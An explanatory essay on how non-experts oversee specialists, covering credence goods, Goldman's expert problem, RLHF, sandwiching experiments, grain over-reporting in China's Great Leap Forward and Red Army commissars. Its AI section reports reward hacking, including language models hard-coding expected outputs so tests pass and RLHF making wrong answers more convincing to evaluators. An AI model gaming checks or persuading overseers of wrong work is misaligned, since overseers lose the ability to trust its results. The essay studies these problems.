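# How non-experts oversee experts, from party officials and armies to frontier AI

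## What an overseer can and cannot see in a specialist's work

Much skilled work needs the approval of someone who could not have done it. Patients consent to treatment, ministers fund scientists, and AI companies pay people to grade answers from models that may be better at the subject than the graders are. Here, the overseer is the person or body that judges, rewards or restrains the work, and the specialist is the person or AI system that does it.

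For *Health Services as Credence Goods*, Gottschalk and colleagues (2020) sent a man in his twenties with a recent X-ray to 180 dentists in Switzerland to ask whether he needed treatment. His teeth were good apart from one superficial cavity, for which the Swiss guidelines, according to The Journalist's Resource, advise brushing and another look in a year. In 28% of cases the dentist recommended treatment he did not need, and the recommendations differed widely between practices. An ordinary patient would have had no way to tell good advice from bad, but the researchers could because they knew the state of the tooth before the first appointment.

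Such a patient can look at his X-ray for as long as he likes and it will not help, because he cannot read it. He has an expertise gap: he sees the work but lacks the knowledge to judge it. With an information gap, the overseer could judge the facts but does not see them. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, an essay on how laypeople should choose between rival authorities, imagines someone resting in a parked car with closed eyes while a voice nearby names the make and colour of each passing car. The listener knows cars well enough and needs only to open his eyes. (When he does, in Goldman's story, he finds that the speaker is wearing a blindfold.)

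Inspectors, site visits and access to raw records can close an information gap, but they do little for an expertise gap unless the inspector is also a specialist. The overseer then has to decide whether to trust the inspector. Most real cases mix the two gaps. A dentist's patient, for example, can neither read the X-ray nor see what the drill is doing. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mixture among people who direct AI coding systems in plain language, who often lack software knowledge as well as the time and attention to check what comes back. A shortage of time is hard to classify as either gap. An overseer with a free week could close the gap by reading the record, but if he has only an hour, the unread record is as little use to him as one he cannot understand.

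### Four things to look at

An overseer who cannot judge a specialist's work directly can still look at its results, the reasoning the specialist offers, the specialist's track record, and a second specialist's opinion.

For a large class of work, even results are not a safe guide to quality. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the term credence good for a good or service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. *The Economics of Credence Goods* gives repairs, medical treatments, software and a taxi ride in an unknown city as examples. The buyer can tell that the car starts or the tooth does not hurt, but not whether he needed that repair or only a cheaper one. Sometimes he cannot even tell whether the mechanic did the work on the bill. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*,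 remark that customers still worry after they have paid. Overtreatment can even make the results look better, since few of the sound teeth a dentist fills will go bad.

The overseer can next turn to the specialist's reasoning. Goldman calls the statements in an expert's argument exoteric if a layperson can check them and esoteric if not. Most of the premises that matter are esoteric, and a layperson also cannot judge how strongly they support the conclusion. The layperson therefore has to go by how the experts respond to each other. If one expert answers every objection and her rival does not, Goldman counts that as a real but inconclusive sign that she knows more. Schemes for debate between AI systems try to exploit this sign. Quick, smooth replies are a weaker sign, because practised debaters and well-coached witnesses produce them whatever they know.

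A second opinion helps to the extent that the second specialist would have objected had the first been wrong. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule, and a small example carries the algebra. Suppose a dentist says "fill it" for 80% of the teeth that need filling and for 20% of those that do not. His word then multiplies the odds that the tooth needs filling by 80/20, or 4. If a second dentist agrees, the odds change by a further factor:

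P(second agrees, given that the first said "fill it" and the tooth needs it) ÷ P(second agrees, given that the first said "fill it" and the tooth does not need it)

If the second dentist examines the tooth alone and with the same skill, this factor is 4 again, and even odds become 16 to 1. If she agrees with her colleague nine times in ten whatever the state of the tooth, the factor is 0.9/0.9, or 1, and her agreement adds no evidence. Goldman's extreme case is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so a thousand followers add no more evidence than one. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting the experts on each side is often a bad idea, but he denies that non-independent opinions are worthless in general and argues that Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. The factor of 1 is correct whenever the second dentist is equally likely to agree whatever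 the state of the tooth, but an overseer seldom knows whether she is.

So the overseer needs to know how the second specialist reached her view and who pays her. Interests are among the easier things for an outsider to find out. Goldman cites a 1999 study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A bias shared by a whole profession is much harder to spot, and it affects every further opinion the overseer gets from that profession. The overseer wants an independent channel, a source of information about the work that the specialist does not control.

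Goldman thinks track records are perhaps the best evidence a layperson can get, because some claims that only experts can judge at first can later be checked by anyone. Hardly anyone today could say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the street there will know on the day, and someone who keeps getting such predictions right must have a method. Laypeople can also see that a mechanic's repairs work or that engineers landed a spacecraft on the Moon, and it is hard to believe that those engineers found a working plan among countless possible ones by luck. But track records help only when the answers eventually become public and the layperson has access to the record. A juror hearing two expert witnesses cannot look up their records. A good record on questions that are eventually settled is also weaker evidence about questions that never are, and most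 questions about credence goods are never settled.

Goldman's conclusion is neither pessimistic nor optimistic. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a reply to Goldman, is more sceptical that assessing the experts will reliably lead a layperson to a better justified judgement. An overseer faces a further complication, which Goldman mostly leaves aside because his layperson only wants to know whom to believe.

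### When approval brings a reward

Overseers pay, promote, fund or retrain specialists based on their judgment of the work, which gives specialists a reason to improve the signs overseers look for as well as the work itself. In a footnote, Goldman cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's warning that demeanour is an especially bad guide where people pay well for a convincing one.

It helps to distinguish true quality, approval and proxies for approval. True quality is how good the work is by the standard the overseer cares about, whether or not anyone can measure it. Approval is the overseer's verdict, which can differ from true quality. A proxy for approval is a measure used in place of the verdict because collecting the verdict each time is slow or expensive, such as a quota met, a test passed or a prediction of what the overseer would say. Each step, from true quality to approval and from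 approval to a proxy, creates another way for bad work to score well.

Goodhart's law holds that a statistical link between a measure and a goal tends to break down once people make the measure a target. Campbell's law holds that the more a measure counts in decisions about people, the more those people will distort both the measure and the activity it tracks. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) separates the two and credits the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with the familiar short version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A measure can fail this way even if nobody cheats. Height goes with skill at basketball, but even among very tall players the best are unlikely to be the tallest, so a coach who selects hard on height alone will be disappointed. Incentives make the problem worse. In another of Manheim's examples, a teacher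 notices that students who ask questions learn more and starts giving marks for questions. The students then ask questions that get in the way of learning.

AI developers build a loop of this kind on purpose. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, to these choices. It scores each answer, and the difference between two scores predicts how often people would prefer one answer to the other. Finally, the developers adjust the chatbot to maximize this score minus a penalty that grows as its output drifts from that of the model they started with. The chatbot thus learns from a prediction of approval, which is two steps removed from true quality. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) survey this method and variants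 that replace the human raters with an AI judge or an automatic checker, such as a set of software tests. They argue that in every case, the reward diverges from true quality. An AI judge has blind spots too, and a checker that looks only at the final answer cannot tell a valid derivation from an invented one.

Reward hacking means scoring well on the rewarded measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) mentions an agent in a racing game that spins in circles to collect points and never finishes the race, and language models that hard-code the expected outputs so that their programs pass the tests. Wang and colleagues also give a stricter definition from earlier work, under which reward hacking occurs only when optimising the proxy makes expected true performance worse. How general the problem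 is remains debatable. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapts a set of simple grid worlds to language models and concludes that reward hacking follows from optimising a proxy with a capable model, whatever the particular training choices. Experiments in simple grid worlds are weak evidence for such a broad claim, although Wang and colleagues reach much the same view from a far wider literature.

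### The same approval from better work or better persuasion

Suppose half of a specialist's answers are right, and the overseer approves 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. That 40% is the false positive rate, the share of bad work that is approved. Out of 100 answers, the overseer approves 45 right ones and 20 wrong ones, 65 in all, so about 69% of the approved answers are right.

If the wrong answers become more convincing, so that 70% of them pass, and nothing else changes, approval rises to 80%. This looks like progress, but the share of approved answers that are right falls to 56%. Approval also reaches 80% if the false positive rate stays at 40% and the specialist actually improves, from 50 right answers in 100 to 80. In that case, the overseer approves 72 right answers and 8 wrong ones.

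| | Right answers per 100 | Right and approved | Wrong and approved | Approval | Approved answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 45 | 20 | 65% | 69% |
| Wrong answers more convincing | 50 | 45 | 35 | 80% | 56% |
| Answers really better | 80 | 72 | 8 | 80% | 90% |

An overseer who sees only the approval figure cannot tell the last two rows apart. Approval is p × a + (1 − p) × f, where p is the share of answers that are right, a is the share of right answers that the overseer approves, and f is the false positive rate. A rise in f can raise the total just as a rise in p can, so the overseer cannot work out p from the total alone. The middle row is reward hacking only in the looser sense, because true quality has not changed. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites a real example, an experiment in which RLHF made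 human evaluators accept wrong answers more often.

### Measuring the overseer's mistakes

To find f, someone has to know which answers are wrong. The Swiss researchers knew this for one tooth. Sandwiching is a way to get this knowledge for AI by having non-experts supervise a model on tasks that experts can later mark. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed choosing tasks at which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another, then looking for ways to help the weaker group match the stronger group's judgements. People who cannot program might supervise a coding model, or people with one language and a dictionary might supervise a translator. The experts have to stay out of the supervision, because if they help, the experiment no longer shows what non-experts can do without them.

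Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran the first small trial, whose two tasks happened to involve both gaps. One used exam questions that require specialised knowledge, an expertise gap. The other asked about a story of some 5,000 words with a five-minute limit, too little time to read it, which is closer to an information gap. Participants could freely question an unreliable chat assistant. Alone, they answered 57% of the exam questions and 49% of the story questions correctly. With the assistant, they reached 75% and 77%, above the assistant's own best scores of 66% and 67%.

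The participants also became more confident, sometimes without good reason. On the exam questions where the group's combined confidence reached its maximum of 99%, 81% of the answers were right. This figure is the last column of the table above, measured on real people, and it could be calculated only because the exam had an answer key. Bowman and colleagues report that participants sometimes accepted false claims because the claims sounded plausible and were hard for them to check.

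The trial was small, with four people per task and 100 questions per condition, and the researchers excluded one other participant from each group for doing too well unaided. They used existing answer keys instead of live experts and showed participants the correct answer after each question, feedback that no overseer of really new work gets. The assistant was a 2022 model, so the percentages are mostly of historical interest.

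The sandwiching design has lasted better, and Zhou and colleagues used it in 2026 to test whether non-experts could specify a website through a series of small multiple-choice decisions. GPT-5's specifications met 67% of the requirements with this method, compared with 50% under free conversation. However, most of the "non-experts" were simulated, and a language model marked the large-scale runs, so any marking mistakes affect the scores. Sandwiching needs a marker who is better than the model. When no available expert can mark the work, the overseer's false positive rate is unknown, and the nearest substitute is a guess based on easier tasks.

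## Grain reports in China's Great Leap Forward, 1958–1961

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China rapidly while raising its harvests. Peasants had to join huge people's communes, and tens of millions left the fields for ironworks, irrigation projects and the cities. Harvests fell, and from 1959 to 1961 a famine killed between 16 million and more than 30 million people, depending on the estimate.

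The overseer was the central leadership in Beijing, and the specialists were the provincial, county and commune officials who reported how much grain the land had produced. The leaders mostly lacked information rather than expertise, since it takes little training to see whether a field has yielded one tonne or fifty, and Mao had grown up in a peasant family.

### Record harvests

On 8 June 1958 officials of a commune in Henan province claimed a wheat yield of 2,015 jin per mu. A jin is half a kilogram and a mu is a fifteenth of a hectare, so this is about 15 tonnes per hectare. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016, preliminary draft) traces the claims that followed. Three days later the record was 2,394 jin. Hubei claimed 4,353 on 18 June, Hebei 5,103 on 30 June and Qinghai 8,585 on 22 September. Officials called these records "sputniks". Rice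 claims began at 3,275 jin in Fujian on 12 July, and by 5 September Guangdong was claiming 60,437.

That last figure comes to about 453 tonnes per hectare, or 45 kilograms of rice on every square metre. A later recalculation put the 1958 national harvest at 200 million tonnes of grain from 128 million hectares, or about 1.6 tonnes per hectare. The Guangdong claim was about 290 times that average, far more than good rice land could explain.

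At least one eminent scientist gave the claims some support. The rocket engineer Qian Xuesen put his name to a short article in *China Youth Daily* on 16 June 1958. It argued, from the sunlight a field receives, that yields could rise to more than twenty times 2,000 jin. Later writers disagree about how much of it he wrote himself. The article described what plants might do with the light in principle and gave no evidence that any field had come near such yields, but a reader without the relevant science could easily miss the difference. To that extent, the leaders also lacked the expertise to judge the claims.

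The records were for showpiece fields, but whole provinces inflated their totals too. Fan and colleagues list 22 provinces, and every one of them over-reported its 1958 harvest. Six of them show the range:

| Province | Reported (million tonnes) | Actual (million tonnes) | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shandong | 50.0 | 12.3 | 308% |
| Guangdong | 30.0 | 10.3 | 192% |
| Henan | 35.1 | 12.7 | 177% |
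| Sichuan | 45.0 | 22.5 | 100% |
| Hunan | 45.0 | 24.6 | 83% |
| Jilin | 6.0 | 5.3 | 13% |

Jilin's officials may have had less to prove in grain because the province's strength was heavy industry. The "actual" column relies on the state's own corrections after the Leap, so it also contains errors, though not nearly as large. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) cites figures showing that grain reports nationwide were inflated by 88% in 1958 and 59% in 1959.

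The false totals did harm because the state based its grain levy on them. From 1955 to 1957 the state had set each area's deliveries from its past yields and held them fixed for three years. In 1958 it switched to the estimated harvest for the coming year and wanted 80 to 90% of the implied surplus. Suppose a village harvests 100 tonnes and needs 70. If its officials report honestly, the surplus is 30 tonnes, the state takes 85% of it, and the village keeps about 74. If they report 150, the reported surplus is 80 tonnes, the state takes 68, and the village keeps 32. Officials who had exaggerated in the summer had to deliver the grain in the autumn. Many accused the peasants of hiding it, searched their homes and cut off their rations. Between 1957 and 1959 the amount of grain the state took rose by 40% while output fell by 13%.

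China's leaders also planned for a surplus. They worried about what to do with so much grain, and Mao proposed leaving some land fallow. The sown area fell by about 10% in 1959, and net grain exports that year reached 4.16 million tonnes, the highest of the decade.

### Why the figures went uncorrected

In many countries, rising prices are the first sign of a grain shortage. But China had closed its private grain markets in 1953, and the state was the only legal buyer and seller and set the prices, so they could not rise in response to a shortage. The party also controlled the newspapers that might have reported hunger, and its own *People's Daily* ran hundreds of articles celebrating the records. Leaders toured the provinces, but local officials staged the tours.

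The National Bureau of Statistics had no field offices and took its numbers from local bureaus, which answered to the local governments whose harvests they were counting. Fan and colleagues cite the memoirs of Xue Muqiao, who directed the national bureau. He had advised provincial bureau heads to report whatever agricultural figures would please their provincial leaders and to keep the real ones in case Beijing asked for them later. So some accurate figures did exist, but the officials who held them had good reason not to volunteer them.

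Recent events had given officials those reasons. Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun, who ran economic planning, had argued for a slower pace, and in 1958 Mao forced both to confess their error in public. Pan Fusheng, the party leader in Henan, lost his post for being cautious. In 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote Mao a long letter criticising the Leap and the false yields, and Mao purged him. Even Peng's letter did not mention famine. A few local officials did report grain shortages that year. Beijing told them to find their own solutions, and some months later the officials reported that the problem was under control, although it had got worse.

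He and Wu tried to measure the effect of fear. In the Anti-Rightist Campaign of 1957–58, the party branded nearly half a million people as enemies. Many were local officials, and many were branded for criticising the party's grain policy. He and Wu took victim counts for 1,389 counties from local histories and compared how counties with many and with few victims changed once the Leap began. An increase from 55 victims to 226, the range covering the middle half of the counties, raised by 11 percentage points the chance that officials left villagers with less than a subsistence ration. The same increase raised the predicted death rate in a famine year from 26 to 28 per thousand. Two earlier purges unrelated to grain policy show no such pattern, which makes it less likely that the results merely reflect some counties being harsher in general.

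The evidence that purges led to false reports is weaker. He and Wu counted the record yields that *People's Daily* attributed to each county. They estimate that the same increase from 55 victims to 226 made such a report only about two percentage points more likely, a result at the edge of statistical significance. But these newspaper reports are a crude proxy for the ordinary returns used to set the levy, so the weak result does not show that fear had little effect on those returns.

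### Promotion

Officials could also hope for promotion. The party's three highest ranks were the Politburo, full members of its Central Committee and alternate members. Farley (2011) explains in *Displays of Loyalty* that the Politburo had only about 20 seats, mostly held by founders of the party and veterans of its guerrilla years. A provincial leader who was already a full member could hardly rise further. An alternate could still become a full member, which brought far more status and power.

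*The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) used this to test whether ambition drove the excesses. If it did, alternates should have taken more grain from their provinces than full members did. The paper reported that provinces under alternates had an excess procurement ratio about 3% higher than those under full members, and about 1.11 more excess deaths per thousand people. By their estimate, political rank alone explained 16.83% of the excess death rate.

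In 2023 the *American Political Science Review*, which published these numbers, issued an expression of concern about *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*. The editors said the article may contain misreported model specifications and wrongly calculated indicators that make its core findings unreliable, and that the original data are no longer available. The effect sizes therefore deserve very little weight.

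Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, had meanwhile returned to the question with a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above a cut-off with people just below it, assuming they differ in little except which side they landed on. The cut-off here was between full and alternate membership. Near it, the gap in grain procurement between the two groups was three times the average gap, as one would expect if the officials closest to promotion tried hardest. But China had fewer than thirty provinces, so few leaders can have been near the cut-off, and Kung was revisiting a thesis he had helped propose.

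Kung also suggests that Mao promoted a few lower-ranked but radical full members shortly before the Leap to show the others that they could still rise too. Ke Qingshi, a strong supporter of Mao's policies who entered the Politburo at about this time, fits this description.

### Telling the superior what he already thinks

Ambition and fear explain why officials wanted to please Mao, but not why pleasing him meant reporting false numbers, since a leader could reward accurate ones. The economist Canice Prendergast gave an answer in "A Theory of 'Yes Men'" (1993). In his model, a superior has no objective measure of a subordinate's work, so he rewards the subordinate according to how closely the report matches his own impression. A subordinate who has no idea what the superior thinks does best by reporting what he found, because that is his best guess at what another informed person would conclude.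 Once he has a hint of the superior's opinion, he does better by shading his report towards it.

A simple formula, with invented numbers, shows the effect:

report = (1 − w) × what the official saw + w × what he thinks the leader believes

The weight w measures the pressure to agree. Suppose an official sees a yield of 2 tonnes per hectare and thinks the leader believes it is 4. If w is 0.5, he reports 3.

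A leader who understands this can work back from the report to the true yield. If he knows that w is 0.5 and that the official thought he believed the yield was 4, he subtracts half of 4 from the report of 3, divides the remaining 1 by 0.5, and gets 2. But he cannot be sure what the official thought he believed. If it might have been 3 or 5, the same report could mean a true yield of 3 or of 1. His estimates will be right on average, but he will not be able to tell a good harvest from a disaster. Heavier pressure makes this much worse. With w at 0.9, misjudging what the official had in mind by 1 tonne throws the leader's estimate off by 9 tonnes, which makes the report practically worthless.

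In Prendergast's model, a rational superior loses information but does not become systematically too optimistic. Fan and colleagues point out that the Great Leap does not fit this model, because Beijing's estimates were far too high. The leaders knew that local officials exaggerated. On 16 November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice premier in charge of agriculture, gave Mao an estimate of 425 million tonnes for the year's harvest, after an allowance for exaggeration, and guaranteed at least 375 million. The true figure was about 200 million. The reports from the 22 provinces add up to roughly 417 million, so if Tan was working from figures like those, his allowance was tiny.

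Fan and colleagues attribute the failure to wishful thinking and groupthink, and add that Mao thought some record-setting was good for morale. Drawing on the historian Thomas Bernstein, He and Wu describe how Mao also needed the records to silence colleagues who had opposed the plan. That gave him little reason to check the figures. The number of reports that agreed may also have misled him, although officials were responding to the same speeches, so their reports were hardly independent.

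Even a better discount would not have made the provincial figures accurate, because provinces inflated their reports by such different amounts. Dividing every report by 2.25 gives roughly the right total for the 22 provinces, but it puts Shandong's harvest 81% too high and Jilin's at half its true size. A leader who set the levy on that basis would still have taken far too much grain from Shandong, and relatively little from Jilin, which had exaggerated least.

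The yes-man model leaves out competition between officials. In its formula, a report always lies between the truth and what the leader seems to believe, so the model can produce a figure like 60,437 jin only if somebody thought Mao already believed in something of that order. The escalation, a quick and extreme case of Goodhart's law, looks more like the result of a contest. Mao encouraged provinces, counties and townships to compete on output, and an official who is competing has to beat his neighbour's latest figure, whatever he thinks Mao believes.

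### What the grain shipments reveal

Fan and colleagues try to infer what each official knew in 1959 from what officials did with the grain, because no archive records this. They call the approach "revealed knowledge", and it depends on who controlled which shipments.

After a harvest, peasants kept some grain for food, seed and animals, paid tax, and sold the rest to the state. Beijing decided how much of the grain the state bought would leave the province, either for other provinces or for export. Another part, called sell-back grain, went back to villages that were short of food. Beijing also controlled this grain until 1958, when a new contract system required provinces only to deliver a net amount and let them distribute the rest as they saw fit. Provinces also ran the granaries day to day and could draw on them without telling Beijing.

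If leaders who know about a famine try to relieve it, their grain shipments can be used to infer what they knew. If Beijing knew which provinces were worst hit, it should have taken less grain out of them, and provincial officials who knew should have sold more back to the villages. Fan and colleagues measured severity in four ways: the fall in grain output, excess deaths, the shortfall in births visible in the 1990 census, and child deaths in a 1988 survey of about 460,000 women. All four measures come from data compiled or corrected after the famine, so Beijing did not have them at the time. For each year from 1954 to 1966, they estimated how shipments varied with severity, controlling for fixed differences between provinces, nationwide changes from year to year, population, urbanisation, procurement and rainfall.

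With the fall in output as the measure, the estimates have a simple reading. For every 100 tonnes that a province's harvest fell below its 1955–57 average, shipments changed by this many tonnes:

| Year | Sent out of the province | Sold back to villages |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 (floods) | −28 | +22 |
| 1956 (floods) | −29 | +26 |
| 1958 | −3 (unclear) | +13 |
| 1959 | +4 (unclear) | +15 |
| 1960 | −4 (unclear) | +11 |
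| 1961 | −12 | +5 |

"Unclear" marks estimates too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In the flood years Beijing took much less grain from provinces with poor harvests. It made no clear allowance for them in 1959 and 1960, and began to do so again only in 1961. On the measures based on deaths and births, provinces that suffered more sent out more grain in 1959. Throughout, provincial officials sold extra grain back to villages that were short of food, but only in limited amounts, because they would have to account for any grain they had quietly released if Beijing checked the granaries.

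The results for sell-back are less uniform than Fan and colleagues suggest. When they use official death rates as the measure, the 1959 link is weak, and it disappears once they control for how radical each province was, measured by its share of party members. The output figures give more consistent results, perhaps because officials saw a bad harvest months before people began to die of it. It seems well supported that the provinces knew their harvests had failed. It is harder to draw conclusions about Beijing from the transfers, because doing so assumes that Beijing would have helped if it had known.

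### Rigid quotas, or a leader who knew

The economists Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) explain the famine's geography in a way that doesn't depend on officials lying about harvests. Deaths were concentrated in provinces that normally grew more grain per head, such as Sichuan, Henan and Anhui, although one would expect famine where food is scarce. They argue that this happened because Beijing set grain quotas in advance and could not adjust them quickly. For example, two provinces might each need 70 units of grain. One normally grows 150 and owes its surplus of 80, and the other normally grows 100 and owes 30. If both harvests fall by a fifth and the quotas don't change, the more productive province keeps only 40 units, while the other keeps 50.

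Fan and colleagues accept that the system was rigid but deny that inertia was the reason. From 1954 to 1958, when a province's harvest fell by a tonne, procurement typically fell by about a quarter of a tonne or a little more. After the 1954 floods, Hubei received 450,000 tonnes of grain, though it normally sent grain to other regions. The relationship between harvests and procurement disappeared in 1959 and 1960, then returned in 1961. If rigidity was built into the system, it is hard to see why it appeared for only two years.

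Their own history contains a possible reply. The contract system of 1958 based net deliveries on 1957 levels, so Beijing introduced a more rigid rule just before the relationship broke down. This could account for some of the pattern even if officials had reported honestly. The two explanations also combine, since a false report raises the quota and a rigid rule then keeps it there. Neither explains the whole death toll. He and Wu cite an estimate that excess deaths in 1960 would have been 27% lower under the procurement policy of 1957, which leaves much of the toll to be explained by the collapse of the harvest itself.

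Mao may instead have known about the deaths and accepted them for the sake of industrialising. If so, the shipments are evidence of his priorities but not of what he knew. Fan and colleagues object that peasants were the party's base, that famines had brought down dynasties, and that Mao did lose standing in the party afterwards. These objections are inconclusive, because leaders often do things that turn out to harm them, and Mao would also have changed course in 1961 if he had tolerated the deaths until they threatened his position. Beijing also had grain it could have used for relief. Its granaries held 16.5 million tonnes in 1960, and China exported 6.87 million tonnes over the two worst years.

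The cut in sown area is better evidence that the leaders believed the reports. A ruthless government might export grain while its people starved, but it would have no reason to plant less unless it expected a surplus. The cut is evidence only of what the leaders believed in the winter of 1958–59, not in 1960, when ten million people died. By then Beijing had seen some reports of shortage and Peng's letter about false yields. Mao may still not have known the scale of the famine, but he had deterred people from telling him by making such reports dangerous to send.

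In October 1960 Mao learned that local leaders in Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan, had tried to hide mass deaths. At least a million people had died there. He sent colleagues to the regions and, apparently unsure that they would tell him the truth, also asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and report what they saw. Liu Shaoqi, the second-ranking leader, spent two months of early 1961 in his home area in Hunan and came back convinced that the reported yields were false and the famine widespread. That year the government cut grain procurement, began sending workers back to the land and imported 5.81 million tonnes of grain.

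## Political commissars over officers in the Red Army, 1918–1942

The Bolsheviks, who took power in Russia in 1917, placed trusted men as political commissars beside the commanders of the new Red Army. The commissars mostly did not understand the work they were watching. Their task was harder than that of Mao's bodyguards, who needed no training to recognise hunger when he sent them home to look at their villages. Leon Trotsky (1923), who built the army as war commissar, explained in *The Red Army on a Peace Footing* that commissars were paired with commanders because the revolutionaries did not know the soldier's trade, while the military men did not know about the revolution or did not want to.

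Political commissars had less military expertise than the Russian officers they oversaw. Unlike the Chinese grain officials, who wanted to please their overseer, some of these officers also wanted theirs to lose the war.

### Hiring the old army's officers

The Bolsheviks had not planned to keep a regular army. They associated standing armies with tsars and coups, and many wanted a militia of citizens who would train while keeping their ordinary jobs. But the German army beat their volunteers at Narva in February 1918, and in March the government had to sign a treaty giving up Poland, Finland, Ukraine and the Baltic states. A civil war followed against the Whites, whose forces included many officers from the old Imperial Army.

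Trotsky hired officers from the old army. Only 8,000 volunteered in the first months of 1918, according to Whitewood's *The Red Army and the Terror* (2012), so that summer the government conscripted the former officers living in its territory. These "military specialists" made up about 75% of Red Army officers in 1918. An incomplete count that Whitewood cites puts them at 53% in 1919 and 42.5% in 1920. They held the top posts for longer, and sixteen of the twenty officers who led the key fronts between 1918 and 1920 came from the old army.

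The party had reason to distrust its officers. Mikhail Muravyov, a former lieutenant colonel who commanded on the Volga, turned against the government in July 1918 and died when local Bolsheviks tried to arrest him. Trotsky later sorted the old officers on his own side into a few idealists, some pen-pushers who had lacked the energy to join the Whites, and some active counter-revolutionaries.

### What a commissar could judge

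Trotsky (1918) set out the commissar's job in a decree of 6 April, available in English as *Trotsky on the Role of Military Commissars*. The commissar saw the reports sent to the commander and countersigned the commander's orders. Orders from a military council, the committee that ran a large formation, were invalid without a commissar's signature. By signing, the commissar vouched that an order had a military purpose, not that it was wise. If he thought an order was bad, he could report his doubts to the council above, but he could block it only if he had grounds to think its motive was counter-revolutionary. The commander alone answered for success in battle. The decree does not mention arresting commanders, although in practice a commissar who suspected treason could call in the political police.

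In principle, this gave each man the part he understood. A party worker can see whether a commander passes on his instructions or keeps suspicious company. But it is hard to judge the motive behind an order without judging its tactics. A traitor who wants to give up a town will order a withdrawal and say that his flank is exposed, and an honest officer whose flank really is exposed will do the same. The commissar can't tell them apart unless he knows how much the flank matters.

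Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 withdrawal orders are treacherous, and that a commissar blocks 60% of those and 10% of the honest ones. He stops 12 treacherous orders and 98 honest ones, so about eight in nine of his interventions are mistakes, and he still signs the other 8 treacherous orders. If he knew tactics, he could block more of the treacherous orders and fewer of the honest ones. Without that knowledge, he could block fewer honest orders only by signing more treacherous ones.

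Trotsky also used a safeguard that did not require anyone to judge tactics. From December 1918 only officers with families in Soviet territory could hold important posts, and an officer who changed sides exposed his family to reprisals. Such a threat may deter open desertion, but it is much less effective against half-hearted service by officers who stay.

### Three rounds of dual command

| Date | Command | What was happening |
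|---|---|---|
| April 1918 | Dual | The army was hiring Tsarist officers as civil war began |
| From 1925 | Single, by stages | Peace, and a much smaller army |
| August 1937 | Dual | Stalin's purge of the officer corps |
| August 1940 | Single | Five months after a costly war with Finland |
| July 1941 | Dual | The fourth week of the German invasion |
| October 1942 | Single | The battle of Stalingrad |

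Trotsky's 1923 order described the commissar system as temporary. Commissars would learn to command, young commanders would learn political work, and in time one person would do both jobs. Training the overseers would have closed the expertise gap, but slowly, and Trotsky warned against rushing it. From 1925, commanders who belonged to the party could take sole command, while other commanders kept a commissar for political matters.

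The official reasons for the later changes are harder to take at face value. In *Commissars Converted into Political Deputies* (1940), the Presidium of the Supreme Soviet, which issued decrees for the state, announced that commissars had fulfilled their basic tasks and that commanders had grown stronger. It did not mention Finland, where a much smaller army had inflicted heavy losses on Soviet troops the previous winter. Eleven months later the Presidium brought commissars back, explaining in *Political Administration of the Red Army* (1941) that war had complicated the commanders' work and that they needed help. The attached order also told commissars to keep "rigid control" over the fulfilment of orders from the high command. By then Stalin had arrested General Pavlov, whose armies had collapsed in Belorussia, so distrust was probably at least as strong a motive as the wish to help.

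The Presidium did not concede that the system had grown out of distrust of the old officers until *Abolition of Military Commissars* (1942). It declared that commanders had now proved their devotion in battle, and that commissars had learned enough about modern war for some to take commands themselves. It said that keeping them as commissars could become "a drag" on the running of the troops. The army also badly needed officers, and TIME's *No More Commissars* reported that the decree would supply thousands of them to replace those who had died that summer.

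Soviet histories are of limited help in telling the real reasons from the official ones. In *A comparative historical analysis of the views of anglo-american and soviet historians*, Bruz (2025) finds that Soviet historians' assessments of the pre-war commissars varied with the date of publication.

### Two signatures on every order

Under dual command, an officer had to consider how an order would look as well as whether it would work. A withdrawal was more likely than an attack to look like treason, so the safer order for the officer could be the worse one for his troops. He could also protect himself by waiting for instructions from above or recording his reasons at length. The commissar signed the order too, so the officer could share the blame if it failed. It's hard to know how often officers behaved like this, because an order written to protect its author looks much like a careful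 one. In the 1920s, many commanders were apparently reluctant to accept sole command because they had lost the habit of initiative or never acquired it.

Officers still had reason to be cautious after the commissars had gone. RAND's *Political controls in the Red Army* (1966), by the political scientist Roman Kolkowicz, describes commanders who faced criticism from party officials, their own political assistants and subordinates of every rank. Their standing depended on political assessments, and the party kept them uncertain about that standing.

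Commissars also had to protect themselves. The April 1918 decree had freed them from blame for military failure, but on 14 August Trotsky warned that if a unit retreated without orders, he would have its commissar shot first, then its commander. *The shootings of Trofimovsky, Panteleev and Gneuchev* quotes the order and notes that the threat was serious. The 1941 rules made the commissar responsible for all military tasks "equally with the commander". A commissar in that position has a strong reason to want the commander to win, but also a reason to interfere in tactics he does not understand. If the battle goes badly, both men will want to give headquarters the same excuse.

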